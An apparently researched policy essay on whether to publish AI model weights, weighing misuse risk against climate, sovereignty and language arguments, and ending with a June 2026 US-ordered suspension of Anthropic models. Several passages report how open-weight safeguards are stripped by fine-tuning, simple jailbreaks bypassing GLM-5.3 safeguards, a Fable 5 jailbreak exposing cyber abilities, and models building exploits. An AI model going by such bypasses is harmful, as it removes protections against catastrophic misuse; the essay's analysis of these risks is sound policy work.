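# Climate, sovereignty and language arguments for releasing AI model weights

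## What open weights are and why misuse is the main objection

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which others build products. By 2025, more than half of those commercially available were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, a summary of a report for policymakers by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable is disputed in AI policy. The main objection is that someone could use a downloaded model to cause a catastrophe. Many of the reasons for publishing weights are unrelated to this risk.

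The US Department of Energy, for instance, has launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the federal government to build on it. Hedlin also wants the government to prefer secure, capable American open-weight models over closed ones when it buys AI for the agencies that gain most from customizing and hosting a model themselves. Most of Hedlin's case concerns safety and competition with China, but this part is practical, since an agency needs its own copy of a model to adapt it to its tasks and keep its data on its own machines.

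Three arguments of this sort come up often. The climate argument is that publishing a trained model spares others the emissions of training their own. The sovereignty argument is that a state with its own copy can run and adapt AI without permission from a foreign company or government. The language argument is that people can adapt a downloaded model to languages its developer neglected.

### What a downloaded copy allows

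A language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model huge amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each passage, and repeatedly adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

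Someone who pays for a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer decides which version runs, what it refuses and when to retire it. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the developer also prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to how the model works. Someone who downloads a model can run it without going through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what users gain: no data goes back to the provider, the only running cost is computing, and nobody else can alter or discontinue their model. Researchers can also look inside it, which some safety work requires. Small models run on a personal device, but large ones need specialized hardware, so computing is still a real cost.

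The most important freedom for at least two of the three arguments is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its own records, or a university on texts in a minority language. The original model is called the base model, and the fine-tuned version is called a derivative.

An open-weight release makes less public than an open-source one. In science and software, open source means that code, data and methods are all public, under licenses that let anyone reuse and change them. Developers of most "open" AI models publish the weights but keep back the training data, and often much of the training code, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The license can also be too restrictive. CSET cites Meta's Llama 2 models, whose weights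 anyone could get but whose terms did not meet the established criteria for open-source software. The OECD therefore treats openness as a spectrum. Most of what follows concerns the weights, because anyone who has them, whether a civil servant or a terrorist, can run the model and adapt it.

### The misuse objection

The objection concerns catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale, mainly with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can restrict the model or switch it off the same day. Open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because others can copy them and pass them on indefinitely, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer who learns of a danger a month after release can do little except warn people.

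The developer also cannot see what happens to the copies. The operator of a closed model can log requests, run classifiers (separate programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges) and ban users. These measures all depend on controlling access to the model, as AISI notes, and no one can monitor a copy on a private machine. Legal terms do little to make up for this. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although the license forbade it.

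The remaining safeguards are inside the model. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. AISI says such training is often easy to reverse, and safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect it. This risk therefore also applies to the university with its minority language.

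Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor and gains from the comparison, though AISI's experience with other open-weight models is consistent with these results.

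No provider can withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. AISI counts this as both a benefit and a risk. The same property worries critics and attracts many users, including governments that want independence from their suppliers.

Still, this shows only that a developer loses control of a model on the day of release. How much that matters depends on what the model lets people do that they could not do before.

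### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models or earlier open-weight models. The OECD recommends assessing it instead of arguing over whether open weights are good or bad in general. If a model's abilities are already easy to get elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI pushed their biological abilities as high as it could to learn what a determined user might get out of the weights. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

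The weakness of marginal risk assessment is its choice of baseline. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 percent over the release before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total after the tenth release is 63 percent higher than at the start. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises against relying on marginal assessments alone. The result also depends on which alternative a release is compared with. Even if a closed model has the same abilities as an open one, it is less useful to an attacker if it refuses dangerous requests and its operator bans people who keep trying.

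### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the argument over baselines depends on the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on a single index of test scores, looking back from an open-weight model to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

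These lags grow by one day every day until the next strong open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November and 93 days behind a month later. The figures also cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka says the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap looks longer for cyberattacks. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities, and on attacks against simulated networks. One of the network attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of those tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to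 ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still well short of the strongest closed American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

The risk from open models can rise sharply even if their lag behind closed models stays steady, because when closed models leap ahead, open ones make the same leap half a year later. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. By September, Fasano and colleagues had found that the open model GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) on its own. In October, Lee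 (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users.

The lag does give defenders time. AISI describes it as a preparation window, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Defenders can also use the open models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, but he also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Neither a browser exploit nor a difficult month for security teams is the kind of catastrophe the misuse objection concerns. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet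 seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

The worry with biological weapons is that a model could substitute for training and experience. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the researchers who ran the key trial, published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). But nobody knew then whether that ability would help a beginner in the lab.

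Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomized trial on the question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who scored the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

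That is a null result, but an imprecise one. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which a real attempt would require.

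The study's other limitation is that its models date from mid-2025. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the RAND research institute reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder tasks. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and only 12 finished, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, found that only 29 had started the lab work with both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent. Wrong advice from the models accounted for part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

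Even the older models did help novices with problems that people solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This slightly strengthens the case for open weights, because the main models in the study were closed, and releasing weights gives up less protection if the safeguards on closed models are already weak. However, anyone can now download a model that is stronger on general measures than those in either study, and no trial of comparable size has tested such a model with novices in a laboratory.

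Developers set their own capability thresholds, at which they commit to stronger protections. Anthropic's internal trials found that AI gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its policy that covers chemical and biological weapons. When a closed model reaches such a threshold, its developer can add filtering and monitoring. Developers cannot enforce these measures on an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, so they have to use the threshold to decide whether to publish the weights at all. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiered release, in which a model's tested capabilities and safeguards determine how openly its developer releases it.

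### Arguments about risk and arguments about benefit

Defenders of open weights answer the misuse objection in two ways, often without separating them. First, they may argue that the risk is small because novices failed in the laboratory, because the information is available anyway, or because outside experts find flaws faster when they can examine the weights, a benefit that CSET lists. Tests can support or undermine these claims about what models can do and what people do with them. Second, they may argue that release brings some other benefit large enough to justify the risk.

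The climate, sovereignty and language arguments are all about the benefits of releasing weights, and a larger benefit does not make misuse less likely. If a careful audit doubled the estimated emissions saved by releasing a model, the chance that someone uses that model to make a pathogen would not change. The same is true if the release frees a ministry from a foreign supplier or gives a neglected language its first good translator. Such a benefit can justify accepting more risk if it is real, requires published weights, and is large enough for the risk in question.

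## The emissions argument: does release avoid duplicate training?

Duplicate training means training a model from scratch when an available model would have done the same work. Data centers run partly on electricity from fossil fuels, so a published model avoids some carbon dioxide emissions each time it lets someone skip a duplicate run.

Developers have made the climate argument in their papers since at least 2022, usually in a sentence or two after a careful estimate of their training emissions. They have rarely tried to estimate the emissions that releasing the weights might avoid. Some of the quantities needed for that estimate are now fairly well measured, but the most important ones are guesses.

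### How developers made the claim

An early version of this argument appears in *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), a paper on a model that learns from video, text and sound. The developers estimated that their work emitted a net 8.23 tons of CO2 equivalent. They thought sharing the model with other researchers might save energy overall.

Meta's researchers made a similar point a year later about their first Llama language models. *LLaMA* (2023) estimated that developing the models emitted 1,015 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, assuming the work used 2,048 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for about five months. The researchers hoped that release would reduce future emissions "since the training is already done" and because some of the models were small enough to run on a single GPU.

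By July 2023, Meta was stating the hope as fact. In *Llama 2* (2023), it estimated that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, had emitted 539 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Meta said it had offset all of this and that open release meant other companies would not have to incur the same costs, but it did not identify any companies that had planned to.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, discussed the argument in a little more detail. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) introduced the institute's OLMo models in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* and estimated that pretraining the version with 7 billion parameters emitted 69.78 tonnes. They hoped that release would let others avoid pretraining from scratch, and wrote in their ethics statement that anyone who did train their own model would be repeating the institute's work and harming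 the environment. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on a later model with 65 billion parameters, likewise argued that full openness could reduce "unnecessary repetition of work". Training that model emitted about 220 tonnes.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 makes a political version of the claim, calling on countries to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". That line does not mention carbon, and equally redundant training runs can produce very different emissions. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model twice, on one computing cluster in Australia and one in Finland, to check that their code ran equally well on Nvidia and AMD chips. The Australian run emitted about 70 tonnes. The Finnish run used LUMI, a supercomputer powered by hydroelectricity, and emitted nothing by LUMI's own figures, or 3.5 tonnes counting the emissions that some researchers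 attribute to hydropower. The two runs were about equally redundant as investments, but the Australian one emitted at least twenty times as much. Apart from the Chinese plan, the argument seems to be rare in government consultations and summit texts, and developers remain its main advocates.

### A formula for the saving

The saving from one release can be written as

avoided emissions = (N × p × E) − D − U

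- N is the number of other developers who would have trained a comparable model.
- p is the probability that the release stops any one of them.
- E is what each of them would have emitted.
- D is the emissions of derivatives that nobody would have made without the release.
- U is the emissions from use that would not have happened without it.

The formula leaves out the developer's own emissions because they occur before the decision to publish and would be the same if the model stayed closed. An exception is a developer who trains a model in order to publish it, as the Allen Institute does. In that case the training emissions count against the release, which lowers total emissions only if it avoids more than the training produced.

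Multiplying averages probably overstates the emissions that release avoids, because the developers who are easiest to deter are likely to be planning smaller training runs, with emissions below the average value of E. A university group may well drop its project when a good model is released, but a company that sells access to its own frontier model won't.

N also depends on which models are already available. If five good open-weight models of a given size exist, a sixth stops hardly anyone from training their own, because developers willing to start from someone else's weights can already do so. The same avoided training runs can't be credited to each of the six releases. Estimates of marginal risk have the same baseline problem. Defenders who say a release adds little risk because similar open models are already out should accept that it saves little training for the same reason.

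### What a training project emits

E is the best-known term. To estimate it, researchers multiply the electricity the chips use by an allowance for the rest of the servers and the cooling, and by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. They disagree mainly about which computing to count.

The most detailed accounting covers Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the GPUs' power draw several times a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the other server equipment and by 1.2 for the data center's overhead, then converted the result to emissions using the Austin, Texas, power company's figure of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Their totals, published in May, include the experiments and failed attempts that developers usually leave out.

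| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 |
| Development (experiments, tuning, failed runs) | 2,757 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 675 |
| Share of manufacturing the hardware | 172 |
| Total | about 4,251 |

Suppose that ten developers would otherwise have trained something like Olmo 3, and that its release has a 20% chance of stopping each of them. On average, two of them stop, for a gross saving of about 8,500 tonnes (2 × 4,251) if each would have repeated the whole project, or about 1,300 tonnes (2 × 647) if each would have repeated only the final runs. If the ten decide independently, there is about a one in nine chance that none of them stops and the release saves nothing.

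Whether the figure is closer to 8,500 or 1,300 tonnes depends on how much of the project a second developer would have had to repeat. Someone with a good published recipe can skip many of the experiments. The Allen Institute publishes its data and code, so a developer who copied Olmo 3 would probably be closer to the lower figure. Most open-weight developers publish much less, so someone trying to match their models would have to repeat more of the work. A developer could therefore save others a good part of E by publishing its methods without releasing the weights.

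Development also accounts for a growing share of total emissions. For the institute's earlier models, it emitted 159 tonnes, about half the 312 tonnes from the training runs. For Olmo 3, it emitted more than four times as much as the final runs. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of stages that now follow pretraining, each of which needs its own experiments. They also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of spending on research computing at three major AI companies.

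The ratio of a project's total computing to that of its final training run depends heavily on how new the work is. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, examined the logs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The whole project emitted 319 tonnes, and training the final models took less than 4 percent of its computing. Total computing was about 6.5 times the final run for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi, and about 40 times for the new speech model. Duplicate training repeats existing work, so 6.5 is the better guide to what a release could spare someone.

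The carbon saved by a release also depends on where the avoided training would have taken place. *LLaMA* estimates that training BLOOM, an open model of about 175 billion parameters, would have emitted 183 tonnes of CO2 equivalent on average American electricity. Its developers trained it on the low-carbon French grid, where the estimate is 27 tonnes. A release that prevents a training run in France therefore saves much less carbon than one that prevents the same run in Texas, and the decision to publish weights does not affect where the prevented runs would have taken place.

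Because the Allen Institute trains models in order to release them, Olmo 3's own 4,251 tonnes should be counted against the emissions its release avoids. At the higher estimate, the release still avoids about 4,250 tonnes more than the project emitted, before counting derivatives and added use. At the lower estimate, the project emitted nearly 3,000 tonnes more than it saved, and would have to stop almost seven developers from repeating the final runs to break even. The carbon saving is therefore a weak reason for undertaking such a project, though this is no criticism of the institute, whose main purpose is scientific.

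### Emissions from derivatives

Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model without telling anybody, so D is hard to observe. The broadest estimate so far, *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that reuse emits little carbon. It covers the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open weights, and estimates the training emissions of each as of August 2025.

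When a developer had reported the hardware and computing time, Wang and colleagues used those figures. When the disclosure was partial, they filled the gaps with typical values from better-documented models. For the remaining models, which included most of the language models, they worked from the number of parameters or assumed the average for similar models. They roughly estimated the arithmetic operations used to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. They converted the operations into electricity and the electricity into emissions.

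The result was about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. Wang and colleagues checked the method against 292 models whose developers had published their emissions. After they removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors, 74 percent of their estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. They put Llama 3.1 405B at 8,176 tonnes, close to the disclosed 8,930, but their estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about half the disclosed figure.

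Fine-tuned models accounted for about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, or 7 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small number of very large pretraining runs cause most of the emissions.

Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position*, first circulated in January, that derivatives can together exceed the investment in their base model. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours to train and has 146 documented derivatives. They assume each derivative took between 1 GPU-hour, for a light method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and 500, for a full fine-tune. From this they estimate that the derivatives together used between half and three times as much computing as the base model.

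The example doesn't work because even if all 146 derivatives had taken the full 500 GPU-hours each, they would have used 73,000 in total, about 1 percent of the base model's 7.7 million. Matching the base model would take 15,400 fine-tunes of that size.

Their broader claim could still be right, because there are several ways for Wang and colleagues' 7 percent to be too low:

- The threshold of 5,000 downloads excludes nearly everything on Hugging Face, which hosts about 1.7 million publicly accessible models. Many of these are copies or compressed versions that involved no new training, but nobody knows how many are real fine-tunes.
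- Fine-tuned models that companies keep to themselves never appear there.
- The averages in the study imply that only about 500 of the 5,227 models were fine-tuned, at about 8 tonnes each, against 12 tonnes for the others. Fine-tuned models have a small share mainly because there are few of them in the sample. Another 7,000 with the same average would match everything else in it, although less popular models are probably much smaller projects.
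- The study leaves out failed runs and experiments, which weigh more heavily on fine-tuning. In the Olmo 3 project, development took 68.5 percent of the computing for pretraining and more than 91 percent for every later stage.

If the Olmo 3 shares held for every model in the study, counting the missing experiments would multiply pretraining emissions by about three and fine-tuning emissions by about eleven. Fine-tuning would then add about a quarter to the emissions of the other models, compared with 7 percent before. That is probably too high, since few people who fine-tune models run as many experiments as a research institute does. Even at that level, fine-tuning would emit far less than the base models.

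Making a derivative is also taking more computation. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The model attempts problems repeatedly, and training rewards the successful attempts. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the final stages of this training took about 97,000 GPU-hours, more than all 146 Llama 3 derivatives would have used at Raza and colleagues' upper limit. A few hundred such independent projects could use as much computation as pretraining a large base model.

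Nobody currently has the data to settle the question. Raza and colleagues checked five derivatives on Hugging Face and found that none reported computing time, energy, carbon or water, which is a good argument for their proposal that developers attach a short standard footprint report to each release. The formula counts only derivatives that would not otherwise exist, so someone who would have fine-tuned a different base model instead adds nothing to D. Based on the two papers together, I think D is usually a modest deduction, unless the release leads to many expensive reasoning models.

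### Emissions from use

Each use of a model emits carbon. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) ran several small open models on a single GPU and sent them 2,400 chat prompts at different speeds. They then calculated how many requests it would take for the emissions from use to equal those from training.

Emissions from using OLMo 2 7B would match the 52 tonnes from training it after about 1 billion requests if they arrived one per second, or about 21 billion if they all arrived at once. The gap is wide because a GPU uses far less energy per request when it processes many together. For most of the models, the break-even point was between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of requests, which Morrison and colleagues estimate production systems can reach in weeks to months. They simulated the requests and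 counted only GPU power, so the real break-even points probably come sooner.

ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, OLMo 2 7B would pass its break-even point in between ten hours and nine days. Few open models have an audience that large, but the comparison shows that a small model's training emissions are low compared with those from heavy use.

At the slower rate, a request to OLMo 2 7B emits about 0.05 grams, so 26 billion added requests would cancel the worked example's saving of 1,300 tonnes. The answers in the simulation averaged around 200 tokens, while Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt during training. If emissions rise in proportion to length, roughly half a billion answers of that length would cancel the saving, and fewer still for a model larger than 7 billion parameters.

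However, only added use belongs in U. If a company moves its customer service from a closed model to an open one, the requests would have happened anyway. The switch changes the energy each request takes, which may rise or fall. A small model on a laptop may use much less than a huge closed model in a data center. But a large provider can combine requests from thousands of customers, while an organization that runs its own copy may leave a GPU handling one request at a time. In the simulation, handling requests one at a time made OLMo 2 7B about twenty times as carbon-intensive per request.

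Release may also increase total use. Economists call it a rebound effect when something becomes cheaper or more efficient and people use more of it, which reduces the saving. In the extreme case, known as Jevons' paradox, total consumption ends up higher than before. Free weights remove the cost of training for everyone but the original developer, and any company with GPUs can sell access to the model, which tends to push prices down. Morrison and colleagues suspect that Jevons' paradox already applies to small models, which are cheap to run and so are appearing in many new products. Raza and colleagues think the conditions for a rebound are in place but accept that nobody has firmly established cause and effect. Groeneveld and colleagues say their own carbon estimate leaves out rebound effects.

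If release raised the world's use of AI by even a small fraction of a percent, the extra emissions could exceed all those it saved in training. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use about 945 in 2030. At the average carbon intensity of the world's grids, the 2024 figure is roughly 185 million tonnes of CO2. All the training that Wang and colleagues counted, over several years, comes to about 0.03 percent of that. Their figure leaves out closed models and experiments, but only a very large correction would make the training of open models a major source of emissions.

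### Whether release has stopped anyone from training

Every positive term in the formula depends on N and p, and there is little evidence on either. The evidence that exists seems to weaken the argument, because the developers who make the argument have often trained new models when open ones were available.

When Groeneveld and colleagues trained OLMo, the weights of at least six models of about the same size were already public, including Llama 2, Falcon and MPT. Meta had said of Llama 2 that others would not need to repeat its pretraining. OLMo did not outperform these models, averaging 69.3 percent on eight standard tests against 70.5 for Llama 2 and 70.3 for Falcon. Meta had trained the first Llama models after the weights of OPT and BLOOM were public, and Kyutai trained its own language model for Moshi. Several governments have also paid to train national models from scratch although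 open ones existed.

Most of these developers had a reason to train their own model. Meta wanted one that performed better for its size. The Allen Institute wanted researchers to be able to study the training data, the code and hundreds of intermediate versions of the model, which nobody could do with Llama 2 because Meta had released little beyond the weights. By the strict definition, OLMo was not duplicate training, since no available model of that quality would have served the same purpose. These reasons make the developers consistent but weaken the emissions argument, because if most of those who can afford to train a model want something that existing weights cannot give them, then p is low.

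Groeneveld and colleagues wrote that "a large, diverse population of open models" was the best hope for scientific progress. They may well be right, but such a population takes a lot of training. Wanting many independently trained models is hard to reconcile with expecting each release to make the next one unnecessary.

Kyutai's Moshi project gives an idea of how much reusing weights can cut a developer's emissions. The language model took 14 percent of the project's computing, including development, so starting from someone else's open model would have avoided roughly 45 of the 319 tonnes emitted. The rest came from new work on speech, which no release could have replaced.

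The list of developers who trained anyway is a biased sample, though, because they published papers about their models. A company that planned to train a model but downloaded Llama 2 instead would not appear in the literature. The Allen Institute has both trained its own models and fine-tuned Llama 2, which it used to build an earlier family of assistants, TÜLU 2. Without Llama 2, it might have trained a base model sooner, used another open one, or dropped the project.

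Total emissions don't show whether release avoids duplicate training either. Wang and colleagues found that the yearly training emissions of popular models on Hugging Face rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025, a period in which good open weights became plentiful. Without release, emissions might have grown faster or more slowly. A strong open model raises the standard that the next developer has to beat to get noticed, so release could cause some training as well as prevent some. A survey asking organizations what they would have done without a particular model would be more informative than any of these figures.

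Most people who download a model could not have paid for pretraining, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours for Llama 3. They gain a great deal from the release, but their use of it avoids no training emissions, because they would otherwise have used another model or none. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the number of downloads about N, the number of organizations that would have trained their own model without the release. For large models, N is probably a few dozen at most, and these organizations have the strongest commercial or political reasons to train anyway.

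Closed models also spare people from training, which complicates the argument further. A business that pays for access to Claude or GPT has no more need to pretrain a model than one that downloads Llama, and thousands of customers share the emissions of a single training run. The climate argument is therefore an argument for sharing models, and publishing the weights is only one way to do that. Release avoids additional training only among developers whose needs a closed service could not meet, such as a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines or a laboratory that needs to see inside the model. Some of these would otherwise have trained a small model of their own. The emissions they avoid are likely to be tens or hundreds of tonnes, and the money saved is probably worth much more to the developer than the carbon.

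## The sovereignty argument: what downloaded weights give a state

A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines may want a model's weights so that it can run the model there. Governments have the same reason to want weights, and many also fear that a foreign supplier could cut off their access to AI. They want what they call AI sovereignty, a state's ability to obtain, run, adapt and govern AI without permission from another state or a company.

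Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that no nation, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone, because of dependencies throughout the supply chain. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to decide for itself.

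According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, most countries care less about developing a language model themselves than about being able to run, modify and govern one at home. Open weights help a lot with some of these aims and hardly at all with others.

### What a state gains from its own copy

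Foreign authorities can use their own laws to obtain documents that a ministry sends to a closed model. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide access to data. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says concern about such access is pushing middle powers toward domestic computing and open-source models.

Putting the servers inside the country gives a state only partial control over its data. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, meant to keep sensitive data in the emirate, but it runs on the platform of the American company Oracle. A ministry gains more control by running open weights on its own machines, because it then needs no outside company to handle its documents. It gains much less by running the same weights on a rented American cloud.

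Safety measures on closed models can make the data problem worse. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy has a real downside with customers. People worried about misuse want this kind of monitoring, but a defense ministry has good reason to refuse it.

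A state with its own copy can also inspect the model without the supplier's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give Britain's AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had no access to it either. Two months earlier, AISI had published its tests of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it needed no permission to run. Because nobody else can alter the copy, test results still apply months later.

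In a survey by the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and so has an interest in the result, 69 percent of respondents named transparency and auditability as the top benefit of open source for sovereign AI. But weights alone permit only a limited audit. Without the training data, an inspector can't check what the model learned from. And no one has a dependable way to prove from the weights that a model has no hidden behavior, such as writing subtly flawed code when a particular phrase appears.

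Open weights give a state the most for its money when it adapts them. Taiwan built its TAIDE models by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Llama 3 on traditional Chinese and English texts from government and local businesses, with a budget of $7.4 million, according to a comparison of national models in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland had trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus itself is well below the frontier. Ticino needed only the model's weights from outside, and it kept its documents private.

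Finally, downloaded weights give a state continued access, because no supplier or foreign government can switch off a copy on the state's own machines. Until June 2026, this advantage was mostly hypothetical.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

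The government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 and access its cyber abilities. Anthropic called the method narrow and said it had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Lawfare, the administration considered the jailbreak serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Whichever account is right, foreign governments had no say in the decision.

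The cutoff affected close allies. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that it extended to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and that AISI was among the institutions affected. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the withdrawn model and British researchers had been studying it.

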